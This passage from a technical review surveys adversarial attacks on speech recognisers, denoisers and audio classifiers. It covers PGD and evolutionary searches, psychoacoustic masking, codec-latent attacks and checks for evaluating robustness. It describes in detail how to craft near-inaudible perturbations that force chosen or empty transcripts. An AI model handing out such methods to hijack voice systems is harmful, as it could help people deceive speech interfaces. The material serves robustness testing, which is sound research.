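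Their first report had the opposite error. The code ran several attacks in a row and measured ε from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could be up to ten times too large. They now save each adversarial example to disk and check it with a separate script. For audio, that script should reload the sound file, confirm that no sample differs from the original by more than ε, and run the complete model. The file's precision matters when ε is small, since 16-bit audio has steps of about 0.00003.

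### Gradient-free searches on speech recognisers

*Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018) used evolutionary algorithms for targeted and untargeted attacks on the speech recognisers DeepSpeech and Kaldi. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate perturbations, scores each by running the model, then combines and randomly alters the best ones to produce the next generation. It needs no gradient, so a flat or broken gradient can't stop it. It can still get stuck, and it needs many queries. *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022), a survey, describes the query count as an unsolved problem.

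Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, evolved one burst of noise to disrupt many recordings. They used 100 candidates, 30 generations and ten training recordings, or about 30,000 transcriptions for one perturbation. The same settings would take about 3,000 transcriptions for a single recording. 100-step PGD needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

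On wav2vec 2.0, the evolved noise raised the average word error rate on new recordings from 7.1% for clean speech to 50.5%, while random noise made little difference. The search was much less effective on Whisper. Most changes to the noise did not change Whisper's transcript, so the algorithm had little to guide it, and the same audio could also produce different transcripts on different runs. On average, noise evolved on wav2vec 2.0 degraded Whisper's transcripts more than noise evolved on Whisper. A failed evolutionary attack on Whisper is therefore poor evidence that PGD has found every effective attack.

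Someone checking their own model can make this search more useful by scoring candidates on the model's loss, which changes even when the transcript doesn't, and by fixing the decoding so that the same audio always gives the same result. They must also clip every candidate to the PGD budget. Reif and colleagues limited the noise's average energy instead of its amplitude at each sample, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those of an L∞ attack.

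### The same attack in different libraries

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack's score is the reduction in robust accuracy it achieves across all perturbation budgets, as a percentage of the reduction achieved by using the best attack for each image. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9%, iterated FGSM 94.6% and targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%. None reached 100%, so combining attacks still lowers robust accuracy further.

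Scores also depended on the implementation. Auto-PGD scored 97.5% in its original code but 77.5% in the ART library, where extra restarts used up the allowance. On ImageNet photographs, the original code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib version 97%, apparently because AdvLib used the DLR loss by default. A tester should report the library, version and loss, since the name "Auto-PGD" alone doesn't identify the attack.

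AttackBench covers only image classifiers. Audio seems to have no equivalent public ranking of attacks, so testers can't use one to check whether their attack is weak. The nearest counterpart, *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), measures how robust speech recognisers are, not how well attacks search.

### Why a smooth loss curve is not enough

An attack's loss can rise smoothly and level off even when the run has settled on a poor local optimum, so a curve with this shape is not enough reason to trust the attack.

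*Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded 3,000 PGD runs on each of three small networks that classify clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Two had adversarial training, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Their average losses rose similarly and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but at ε = 0.2 one network had a robust accuracy of 8.35% and the other 68.24%. The study concludes that smooth loss curves don't separate weak models from strong ones.

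That comparison overstates the case, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1. At that budget the networks had similar robust accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%, so we would expect similar curves. The result does show that a curve recorded at one budget isn't reliable evidence of robustness at a larger one.

In the study, the step at which each input first fooled the model was a better signal. The undefended network was usually fooled after one step, while many inputs had still not fooled the network trained at ε = 0.2 after all 20. If new inputs are still fooling a model at step 20, a tester has reason to run the attack longer, because more would probably succeed by step 100.

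### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A tester attacks a keyword spotter that has a noise filter in front of it, using 1,000 recordings and ε = 0.002. The tester first runs the attack on a copy of the spotter without the filter, using cross-entropy loss and 20 steps of 0.0001, then tests the altered recordings on the full system. Robust accuracy is 62%.

| Check | Result | Response | Robust accuracy |
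|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | Zero on 1 of 10 recordings | Use the margin loss | 57% |
| Unstable predictions | V no higher than 2% | None | 57% |
| Silent success | 2% of recordings | Keep every success | 55% |
| Incomplete optimisation | D above 1% on 30% of recordings | Use 200 steps of 0.0002 | 47% |
| Transfer failure | 4% of recordings | Include the filter in the attack | 43% |
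| Unbounded attack | Succeeds on 10 of 10 | None | 43% |
| Larger ε | Accuracy falls steadily to 0% | None | 43% |
| Restarts | 41% with 10, still 41% with 20 | Keep 10 | 41% |
| Gradient-free search | No new successes | None | 41% |

The model never changed, so at least 210 of the 620 recordings that first looked robust had adversarial examples all along. Fixing the search in this order also saves time. Twenty restarts of the original attack would have had the same zero gradients and short runs, so the result might have stayed close to 62%.

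### What passing every check does not prove

Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known bugs but can't show that a program has none, so the 410 remaining recordings may still have adversarial examples within the budget. In the networks of Zhou and colleagues, most of the planted examples stayed hidden from both PGD and AutoAttack.

So 41% remains an upper bound on the spotter's true robust accuracy. Exact search or another certified method could in principle determine whether each remaining recording has an adversarial example, but only among perturbations of up to 0.002 per sample.

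## How the size and shape of the search region affect audibility and success

An attack with ε = 0.002 may change every sample of a recording by up to 0.002, but people hear that change more easily in quiet passages than in loud ones. A change of 0.002 is 1/250 the size of a speech peak of 0.5, or 48 dB quieter. In a pause where the background noise reaches only 0.0005, the same change is four times as large as the noise, or 12 dB louder, and a listener may hear it as hiss.

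An L∞ ball allows the same maximum change, ε, to every audio sample. This is too much in the pauses and too little in loud passages, where a bigger change could go unheard. The limit also takes no account of frequency, even though a loud sound hides quieter sounds of similar pitch. Shrinking ε until the pauses sound clean may leave no adversarial examples in the region.

### Measuring distortion in decibels

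Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the recording:

relative distortion = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

A more negative number means a quieter perturbation. Doubling the amplitude adds about 6 dB, and multiplying it by ten adds 20 dB.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares total energies instead, and a higher number means a quieter perturbation:

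SNR = 10 · log₁₀((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / (δ₁² + … + δₙ²))

Relative distortion depends only on the largest sample in the perturbation and the largest in the original audio. Suppose a three-second clip has a peak of 0.5 and a root-mean-square level of 0.05. A perturbation that changes one sample by 0.002 has a relative distortion of −48 dB, and so does one that changes all 48,000 samples by 0.002. The first has an SNR of 75 dB, and the second has an SNR of 28 dB.

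SNR reflects that difference but does not account for timing. Moving the perturbation's energy from the loud words into the pauses makes the perturbation much easier to hear without changing the SNR. Segmental SNR, which averages the ratio over short stretches of audio, reduces this problem. None of these measures accounts for frequency.

### Three ways to keep a perturbation small

PGD with a fixed bound is suitable for testing robust accuracy, but it only keeps the perturbation within ε and does not minimize it, so the perturbation is often louder than it needs to be.

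An attack can instead add a penalty on size to the loss. Suppose the perturbation has a single entry, the model makes the desired mistake once δ reaches 0.004, and the loss falls steadily as δ grows. The attack minimises δ² − cδ, where c weights the mistake against the size, and the minimum is at δ = c/2. With c = 0.006, the attack stops at 0.003 and fails. With c = 0.020, it succeeds at 0.010, which is 8 dB louder than necessary. Only c = 0.008 gives the smallest successful perturbation, and the right weight differs between recordings.

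Carlini and Wagner combined a penalty with a bound that shrinks. They first tried penalising the peak of the perturbation, but this kind of search tends to oscillate. Only the largest sample affects the penalty, so pushing it down just makes another sample the largest. They therefore solved

minimise (δ₁² + … + δₙ²) + c · L(f(x + δ), t), with relative distortion at most τ

They started with a large τ. Each time the search produced the target transcript, they lowered τ and continued from the current perturbation, until the search could no longer produce it.

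Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used a similar schedule with sign steps. Their bound started at about 0.06 of full scale. Every ten steps they checked the transcript, and if it matched the target, they cut the bound to 80% of its current value or of the perturbation's peak, whichever was lower. Each cut lowered the bound by at least 1.9 dB.

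A shrinking bound gives the smallest distortion that the search could reach, which may not be the smallest that works.

### How much distortion different targets need

Carlini and Wagner's search reached every target on DeepSpeech, where a single gradient step had failed, with a mean relative distortion of −31 dB (95% interval −15 to −45 dB). They compare 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the ambient noise of a quiet room. If the speech peaks at 0.5, the largest change at −31 dB is about 0.014, seven times the budget of 0.002.

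They then replaced the loss with a capped margin for each time frame, so characters that were already right no longer affected the search. Each frame also had its own weight, so one difficult character didn't force a high weight on all the others. Mean distortion fell to −38 dB, less than half the previous amplitude.

Some of that gain may come from an easier test. The quieter examples worked reliably only with a greedy decoder, which picks the most likely character in each frame. With beam search, which compares several candidate transcripts, the output was often close to the target but not exact.

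| Goal on DeepSpeech | Mean relative distortion | Largest change at a speech peak of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty transcript | below −45 dB | below 0.003 |
| Chosen sentence, better loss, greedy decoder | −38 dB | 0.006 |
| Chosen sentence | −31 dB | 0.014 |
| Chosen sentence, starting from classical music | −20 dB | 0.050 |
| 50 characters per second, the model's maximum | −18 dB | 0.063 |

Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB of distortion, so a target 30 characters longer needs about 3 dB more, or 40% more amplitude. Longer original phrases made the attack easier. Carlini and Wagner suggest that a long phrase already contains many of the sounds the target needs, so the attack can silence the other sounds with little distortion.

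These minimal perturbations are fragile, because a search that keeps lowering the bound ends where the model only just outputs the target. Carlini and Wagner could undo them with a little random noise. Making the attack survive noise at −30 dB required about 10 dB more distortion (roughly three times the amplitude), and making it survive MP3 compression required about 15 dB more (roughly six times). A tester who reports a minimum distortion should therefore say what processing the adversarial example has to survive.

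### How a masking threshold replaces the ball

A masking threshold sets a separate limit for each moment and frequency. Qin and colleagues compute it from the original recording in four steps:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples. Use a Fourier transform to measure the level at each frequency, scaled so that the loudest is 96 dB.
2. Find the maskers. A masker is louder than the frequencies on either side of it, above the quietest level that people can hear at its frequency, and the loudest sound within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides most of the hearing range into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies.
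3. Calculate how much each masker hides. Its threshold starts a few decibels below its own level and falls with distance in Bark.
4. Add the power of all these thresholds to that of the threshold in quiet.

By the masking formulas, a masker of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz hides sounds of up to about 72 dB at its own frequency. It hides sounds of up to 59 dB one Bark higher, near 1,170 Hz, but only up to 45 dB one Bark lower, near 850 Hz. A loud sound can therefore hide a louder perturbation above it in pitch than below it.

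A silent pause contains no maskers, so only the threshold in quiet limits the perturbation there. This limit corrects the main fault of the L∞ ball, but it depends on an assumed playback level. A listener who turns up the volume may hear a perturbation that was calculated to be inaudible.

### Thresholds as a brake on the gradient

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues took their thresholds from MP3 compression, where they determine which parts of a sound can be discarded. At every step of their targeted attacks on the speech recogniser Kaldi, they multiplied the gradient at each time and frequency by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor was small where the perturbation was just below the threshold and zero where it was at or above it. A tolerance λ let the perturbation exceed the threshold by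 a set number of decibels.

These are the results for speech after 500 steps. The word error rate compares Kaldi's output with the target, so a low rate means a successful attack.

| Tolerance λ | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
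| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

Many of the attacks that failed at 500 steps probably did so because the search hadn't finished, so the high error rates at the bottom don't mean that quiet adversarial examples are rare. In another experiment, Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps and avoided targets that were too long for the recording. Only nine of 100 attacks failed even in the worst setting, which was music with λ = 0.

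A better search also made the perturbations quieter. The attack must place each sound of the target at some point in the recording. Using an alignment algorithm to time the sounds, instead of spacing them evenly, reduced the word error rate at λ = 20 from 64.29% to 36.43% and the excess from 7.04 to 5.49 dB.

SNR was 21.76 dB at λ = 20 and 19.38 dB at λ = 0, which makes λ = 0 look noisier even though its perturbations exceeded the thresholds by less. Listeners rated λ = 0 slightly higher than λ = 20 on average, but the difference was not significant.

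In one listening test, 22 people transcribed original and adversarial speech almost equally well, with word error rates of 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody understood the hidden sentence. This shows that the speech was still clear, but it doesn't show that the perturbation was inaudible. In a second test, people rated the sound quality against the original. The thresholds improved the ratings significantly, but listeners usually rated the original higher.

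### Thresholds as a penalty

Qin and colleagues used the excess over the thresholds as a penalty:

loss = cross-entropy towards the target + α · average excess over the thresholds

They found this hard to minimise from a large perturbation, so they split the attack into two stages. The first stage was the search with a shrinking L∞ bound. The second stage removed the limit on amplitude and ran 4,000 steps on the combined loss. During these steps, they raised the weight α by 20% when a check found the target transcript and lowered it by 20% when a less frequent check did not.

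The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings tested with Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser. Eighty people recruited online then compared 100 of the results with examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method for the same targets.

| Listeners' answer | Unaltered audio | Masking thresholds | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This clip contains noise" | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the original as more natural than the altered clip | – | 66% | 82% |
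| "These two clips are identical" | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so people who heard a single clip didn't notice the masked perturbation. When they could also hear the original, they picked it out 66% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who receives an adversarial recording usually has no original, so the single-clip test is closer to a real attack, but showing that a perturbation is inaudible requires the side-by-side test.

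Hiding a perturbation from listeners competes with making it survive a room. None of these masked examples worked in simulated rooms. Versions that Qin and colleagues optimised for random rooms succeeded 63% of the time, but every listener heard noise in them. Adding the masking penalty reduced the share of listeners who heard noise to 83%, against 6% for clean audio, but also reduced the success rate to 50%.

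A defence can also use this trade-off. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a speech recogniser designed to force perturbations into the audible range. Attacks on it could still succeed, but listeners in a test could hear the perturbations. Robust accuracy at a fixed ε might not show this benefit at all.

### Projecting onto the thresholds with PGD

PGD can treat the thresholds as the boundary of its search region. Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, project the perturbation after each gradient step as follows:

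1. Convert the perturbation into levels at each time and frequency with a short-time Fourier transform.
2. Where a level P exceeds its threshold θ, multiply the amplitude by 10^((θ − P)/20). Leave the phase and all other levels alone.
3. Convert the result back into a waveform.

Where the threshold is 40 dB, reducing a 46 dB perturbation to the threshold roughly halves its amplitude. As in an L∞ ball, each limit applies separately, but the limits vary with the sound.

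Schwarzer and colleagues point out that this step doesn't always find the nearest point in the region, so it isn't strictly a projection. The windows also overlap, so converting back to a waveform may push some levels slightly over their thresholds again. A tester should check the finished audio file against the thresholds.

### Four speech denoisers

Schwarzer and colleagues used this method on four open-source denoisers, models that remove background noise from speech. A denoiser outputs audio, so the attack needs a loss that measures how bad the audio is. They minimised STOI, an automatic intelligibility score that compares the output with the clean speech. Mean squared error was a poor alternative because the attack could raise it just by making the denoiser leave the noise in. Neural quality scores also failed, because the attack fooled the scoring network.

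They also extended the thresholds in time, because a loud sound can hide quieter ones for up to 100 milliseconds after it and 20 milliseconds before it. Listeners in earlier studies had still heard supposedly masked perturbations, so they then lowered every threshold by 12 dB, to a quarter of its amplitude.

The next table gives the average change in STOI from a denoiser's input to its output for 20 recordings with light noise and reverberation. Each attack ran for 5,000 steps.

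| Denoiser | Change without attack | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full-SubNet+ | +0.035 | −0.338 |
| FRCRN | +0.057 | −1.034 |
| Demucs | +0.031 | −1.082 |
| MP-SENet | +0.036 | −1.258 |

Without an attack, all four made speech slightly more intelligible. Under attack, the last three turned it into gibberish, even when the recording had almost no background noise to hide the perturbation.

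Full-SubNet+ resisted the attack better than the other models because its gradients exploded, often reaching a length of 10³⁰ or more. Its results also varied more between recordings. Schwarzer and colleagues don't count this resistance as real robustness, and suggest that an attack without gradients might do more damage. The search seems to have stalled in a region that does contain adversarial examples.

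PGD also worked better than both FGSM and Lagrangian dual descent, a penalty method related to the one Qin and colleagues used. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

To compare search regions of different shapes fairly, the researchers adjusted several constraints until each allowed about the same damage to Demucs, a STOI change of roughly −1.1. Simple L∞ and L2 limits on the spectrogram put energy at times and frequencies where it is easily heard. Including masking over time let the researchers lower the thresholds by a further 3.6 dB for the same damage, to 12 dB below the calculated level instead of 8.4 dB. The unmodified thresholds of Qin and colleagues allowed a stronger attack, with a change of about −1.4, but gave the most audible result. The researchers judged audibility themselves, using one recording, so the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement.

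The team also tried lowering the thresholds by 8 dB and by 16 dB. With the 8 dB reduction they could hear crackling, which disappeared at lower thresholds. Lowering the thresholds weakened the attack mainly on recordings with little noise and no reverberation, which have fewer places to hide a perturbation. In simulated rooms, the team could lower the thresholds by only 6 dB, and slight crackling returned.

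Other attacks worked less well within such tight limits. Perturbations computed on one denoiser had almost no effect on the others, and a single perturbation applied to many recordings did only slight damage. Targeted attacks could raise the STOI score for the chosen sentence above 0.5, but a listener heard at most a faint robotic trace of it.

### The 15-person listening study

Schwarzer and colleagues tested audibility by giving 15 audio and multimedia researchers an ABX test, in which a person hears versions A and B, then decides which one matches a third clip, X. The participants judged 12 pairs and were right 59% of the time on average. This was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, because the lower limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 47.8%.

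The result supports the claim that the perturbations are hard to hear, but not the claim that nobody hears them. Listeners would score 59% if they heard a difference in 18% of pairs and guessed on the rest. Scores varied a lot between people and clips, and the team acknowledges that a less conservative statistical test might have found a significant effect.

The study also lowered the thresholds by 16 dB, rather than the 12 dB used in the main experiments, and left out Full-SubNet+. It therefore provides little evidence about whether people could hear the perturbations in the main experiments. In a separate transcription task, the participants understood the attacked recordings reasonably well but almost nothing of the denoised versions.

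### Sweeping the budget on speech enhancers

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) measured how success and audibility change with the perturbation budget ε. The attacks tried to make enhancers, which clean up noisy speech, output a different sentence. They used PGD with the gradient brake of Schönherr and colleagues and limited the perturbation to an L2 ball on the spectrogram, so ε is not comparable with a waveform budget.

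These averages are over 100 pairs of recordings, with λ = 20, for an enhancer that predicts the clean speech directly. POLQA is an automatic estimate of sound quality, here comparing the attacked input with the original, and higher scores are better.

| ε | Word error rate against the target | SNR | POLQA of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117% | 32.5 dB | 4.59 |
| 6 | 45% | 21.2 dB | 4.03 |
| 10 | 20% | 12.9 dB | 3.19 |
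| 15 | 17% | 5.6 dB | 2.26 |
| 20 | 19% | 0.5 dB | 1.84 |
| No limit | 23% | 7.7 dB | 2.40 |

Most of the gain in success comes between ε = 3 and ε = 10. Above ε = 10, the perturbation gets much louder with almost no benefit to the attacker. With no limit on the perturbation, the error rate rises slightly, perhaps by chance or because the larger region was harder to search.

The SNR figures are useful for comparing rows, but not for comparing this attack with others. If the perturbation uses its full L2 budget, halving ε should raise the SNR by 6 dB, but going from ε = 20 to ε = 10 raised it by 12.4 dB. Either the attack did not use all of the smaller budgets, or the budget and the SNR are measured on different scales.

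Makarov and colleagues then fixed ε at 10 and varied the tolerance. Tightening λ from 20 to 0 weakened the attack, as expected, raising the error rate from 20% to 137%. It also made the audio sound worse by both measures, lowering the SNR from 12.9 to 7.9 dB and POLQA from 3.19 to 2.55. The brake stops further steps at a frequency once it exceeds its threshold but doesn't bring the level back down, whereas projection onto the thresholds would.

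The team also attacked a diffusion model, which builds its output from random noise in many small steps. Even with no limits on the attack, the error rate was 47%, compared with 2% for the direct enhancer. The team describes diffusion as inherently robust, but an unlimited attack could replace the input with a clean recording of the target sentence, so the search probably missed successful perturbations. Freezing the random noise cut the error rate to 27%, which suggests that randomness made the search harder.

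Makarov and colleagues assessed audibility with automatic scores and ran no listening test. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) had 200 volunteers judge adversarial versions of music tracks and concluded that existing scores don't match human hearing closely enough.

### Easier goals need less distortion

The smallest successful perturbation also depends on what counts as success. If every outcome that satisfies a strict goal also satisfies a looser one, the looser goal never needs a larger perturbation and may need a much smaller one.

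Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, compared two such goals on small versions of Whisper. They computed a single 0.64-second sound to play before any recording. Complete suppression had to produce an empty transcript, while partial suppression only encouraged Whisper to stop within the first few tokens. These are their results for the smallest model:

| ε | Complete suppression: empty transcripts | Partial suppression: empty transcripts | Partial suppression: word error rate |
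|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 4% | 9% | 97% |
| 0.0025 | 74% | 43% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

A random sound of the same size left the word error rate at about 37%. So ε = 0.00125 appears to be enough to ruin the transcript, but reliably producing an empty transcript takes four times that amplitude, or 12 dB more.

The 97% word error rate probably overstates the damage from partial suppression, given the other measurements at that budget. The transcripts were only about 10% shorter than with a random sound, and their BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct wording, fell only from 0.65 to 0.56. Carlini and Wagner's results on DeepSpeech are better evidence that suppressing speech takes less distortion than producing a chosen sentence, since an empty transcript needed at least 14 dB less.

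On a larger Whisper model, partial suppression worked less well than complete suppression, although it is the easier goal. At ε = 0.005, complete suppression emptied 98% of transcripts, but partial suppression reached a word error rate of only 53%. An empty transcript satisfies both goals, so the search region contained sounds that would have achieved partial suppression far better. Wong and Shen report that the search for partial suppression had not converged.

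They also judged audibility by the size and length of the sound, without a listening test. Even ε = 0.00125 is 8 dB above background noise of 0.0005, and the sound plays before the speech begins, when there may be nothing to mask it.

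## Searching outside a small ball around the waveform

A masking threshold reshapes the search region, but it still allows only changes that the original sound should hide. People also accept many changes they can hear. Speech that is slightly faster or higher in pitch still sounds natural, and the words are the same. A small L∞ ball excludes almost all such changes, and several newer attacks search for adversarial examples among these changes.

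### Natural changes that the ball excludes

Delaying a 200 Hz tone with a peak of 0.3 by one millisecond makes no audible difference, but it changes some samples by 0.35, 176 times a budget of 0.002. Raising the pitch by 1%, to 202 Hz, would be hard to notice without hearing the original. Yet after a quarter of a second the two tones are half a cycle apart, and samples differ by up to 0.6.

Similarly, stretching one syllable of speech by ten milliseconds delays everything after it, so nearly every later sample changes. Changing the timbre, for example by making the voice slightly brighter, alters samples throughout the recording.

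An attack on a model that identifies speakers may change the words, because the model should give the same answer whatever the person says. For a speech recogniser, changing the words changes the correct transcript. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023), an attack that changes how a sentence is spoken, therefore rules out even replacing a word with a synonym.

### Searching on the inputs of a decoder

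To make large changes without producing noise, an attack can work through a decoder, a network that turns a compact description of a sound into a waveform. A neural audio codec has a decoder, paired with an encoder that produces the description. A vocoder does the decoder's job for speech features such as a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy over time in frequency bands spaced roughly as the ear separates them. The attack perturbs the description instead of the waveform:

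x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and δ now has one entry for each number in the encoder's output. The possible values of that output make up the latent space.

Suppose that a decoder has a single input z and produces a tone of 200 × (1 + z) Hz. The gradient with respect to z adds up the effects on all n samples:

dL/dz = (∂L/∂x₁)(dx₁/dz) + … + (∂L/∂xₙ)(dxₙ/dz)

The first factor in each term is the ordinary gradient for that sample, and the second is how much the sample changes with z. Setting z to 0.001 raises the pitch by only 0.2 Hz, but near the end of a one-second clip it changes samples by up to 0.35. A small change in z can change the waveform a lot because one latent number controls many samples at once.

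A real decoder has thousands of inputs, but backpropagation works the same way. The gradient passes from the attacked model to the waveform and then back through the decoder, whose parameters stay fixed. PGD can run as before, with a limit on each entry of the latent perturbation.

Encoding and decoding alter the sound even when δ is zero, so a tester needs a control that goes through both networks without an attack. In the feature-vocoder experiments of Liao and colleagues, Whisper's word error rate was 6.6% when the attack loss was removed, compared with 4.75% for the original speech. The vocoder therefore caused few of the errors seen under attack.

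### Three search spaces for one speech-quality model

*Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) compares search spaces directly. UTMOS is a model that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of a speech recording on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers use it to evaluate speech synthesis systems and sometimes to train them.

They attacked 30 clean utterances, each three to five seconds long and from a different speaker, in two ways. A score-preserving attack makes the speech sound worse while UTMOS still rates it highly. A quality-preserving attack lowers the UTMOS score while the speech still sounds good. Each attack ran 50 steps on the waveform, on a mel spectrogram that the vocoder HiFi-GAN turned into sound, or in the latent space of the codec EnCodec.

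Each of these searches minimised a loss with two terms, one for the intended change and one for the unwanted change, without a hard limit like ε. Listeners can't rate the audio at every step, so the searches used distance from the original in the search space as a proxy for the drop in perceived quality. Huang and Toda then screened the results with PESQ, an automatic score that compares altered speech with the original.

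Score-preserving attacks worked in all three spaces. UTMOS gave high scores to badly degraded speech, which makes it a risky target for training other systems. Quality-preserving attacks were much harder. Fourteen people rated ten clips of each kind, with these average results:

| Audio | Weight on preserving quality | UTMOS score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 4.30 | 4.46 |
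| Random noise on the waveform | – | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Waveform attack | higher | 3.12 | 3.61 |
| Waveform attack | lower | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| Mel spectrogram and HiFi-GAN | higher | 2.16 | 2.24 |
| Mel spectrogram and HiFi-GAN | lower | 1.35 | 1.96 |
| EnCodec latent space | higher | 2.01 | 3.50 |
| EnCodec latent space | lower | 1.36 | 3.11 |

The EnCodec attack preserved quality best for a given drop in the UTMOS score. Among the three attacks that lowered the score to 1.5 or less, the EnCodec attack was rated 3.11, the waveform attack 2.69 and the HiFi-GAN attack 1.96. The waveform attack received the highest rating of any attack, 3.61, but in a setting where it lowered the UTMOS score only to 3.12.

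A decoder therefore doesn't guarantee natural sound. Listeners rated the HiFi-GAN examples below the waveform examples and about as low as random noise. Even the EnCodec examples were significantly worse than the originals, so no attack in any of the spaces fully preserved quality.

The waveform attack may also have been handicapped by its first step, which filled the recording with white noise from which the search then had to recover. Huang and Toda hypothesise that an unconstrained waveform search immediately leaves the range of speech-like sounds. The step size offers a simpler explanation. They used the optimiser Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, and Adam's first step changes nearly every entry by about the learning rate. That is close to FGSM with ε = 0.01, and random noise with an amplitude of 0.01 cut the listeners' rating from 4.46 to 2.01. A smaller step might have narrowed the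 gap between the waveform and EnCodec.

### A codec attack that takes milliseconds

Optimising a separate perturbation for each recording takes time. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) instead trained a generator, a network that takes a recording's latent description from the Descript Audio Codec and a target class, and outputs a perturbation in one pass. The perturbation can change each latent number by up to 2. During training, gradients pass from the attacked classifier through the codec's decoder to the generator.

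The table gives targeted success rates. The penalty attack is a waveform search in the style of Carlini and Wagner. The fourth column shows the better of two generators that work on waveforms, one of them from Xie and colleagues.

| Task | PGD | Penalty attack | Best waveform generator | Latent generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 30.21% | 92.21% | 96.52% | 97.17% |
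| Speech Commands, 35 words | 12.63% | 66.22% | 93.56% | 77.65% |
| Urban scenes | 77.27% | 96.65% | 95.97% | 94.07% |
| Speaker verification | 12.43% | 82.64% | 78.40% | 99.80% |

The latent generator took less than 7 milliseconds per recording, while PGD took between 1.2 and 6.6 seconds. The generator's time doesn't include training, which is worthwhile only for someone who attacks many recordings.

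PGD's low success rates are weak evidence that the small ball around the waveform limits attacks. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.01. If such a run starts from the original recording, each step either changes a sample's perturbation by 0.01 or leaves it unchanged, so the perturbation can only be −0.01, 0 or 0.01. Xie and colleagues reached a 96% success rate with PGD on a ten-word classifier, although with three times the perturbation budget.

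It is unclear whether the latent space is responsible for the generator's success. A waveform generator beat the latent generator by 16 percentage points on Speech Commands and nearly matched it on environmental sounds. The latent generator had a large lead only on speaker verification, where one of the two waveform generators had failed to train. The experiments do show that a single pass through a trained generator can beat the penalty attack, which took 50 steps per recording, on three of the four tasks.

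The paper presents the codec as a way to avoid audible artefacts, but it reports no audio-quality scores or listening test. A latent change of 2 has no obvious equivalent in decibels, so readers can't tell from the success rates how the examples sound.

### Perturbing speech features

Liao and colleagues tested how their examples sound. Their attack perturbs the output of WavLM, a network that learned general speech features from unlabelled recordings, and rebuilds the waveform with HiFi-GAN. The perturbation δ must stay within a ball in feature space whose radius is 10% of the length of the original feature vector. The loss also penalises features that change abruptly between time frames and energy above 6,000 Hz.

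They computed every attack on an undefended small Whisper model, then played the same audio to defended versions. These are the word error rates on English speech:

| Attack | Undefended Whisper | Low-pass filter | Four adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 6.45% | 5.7–5.9% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 16.28% | 8.1–9.8% |
| PGD with momentum and gradient averaging | 78.84% | 42.04% | 30.3–39.1% |
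| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.43% | 68.39% | 67.2–71.3% |

On the undefended model, the improved waveform attack did slightly more damage than the feature attack. The feature attack has the advantage when something changes between the attack and the test. For example, a filter that removes fine noise has little effect on a perturbation that takes the form of altered speech.

The 8% to 10% error rates in the last column measure how well PGD examples transfer from the undefended model, because PGD never had access to the adversarially trained models' gradients. PGD computed on a defended model could raise its error rate much further. The defended models were trained on perturbations within a small ball around the waveform, and the feature attack leaves that ball, so its success does not show that the defence fails inside it.

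Ten volunteers listened to pairs of original and adversarial clips and heard no difference in 86% of them. When they transcribed the adversarial speech, their word error rate was only 5.47%. The study reports no answers for pairs of identical clips, so it isn't clear how often these listeners would have answered "no difference" for those. In the test by Qin and colleagues, people called two unaltered clips identical 85% of the time. The 86% looks good by comparison, but the listeners and conditions differed.

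### Privacy protection

Someone who wants to keep a call private might accept a changed voice if the other person can still follow the conversation. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao et al., 2025) describes AudioShield, which alters speech so that automatic transcription fails. It encodes each recording with VITS, a speech-synthesis model, adds the same latent perturbation every time, and decodes the result.

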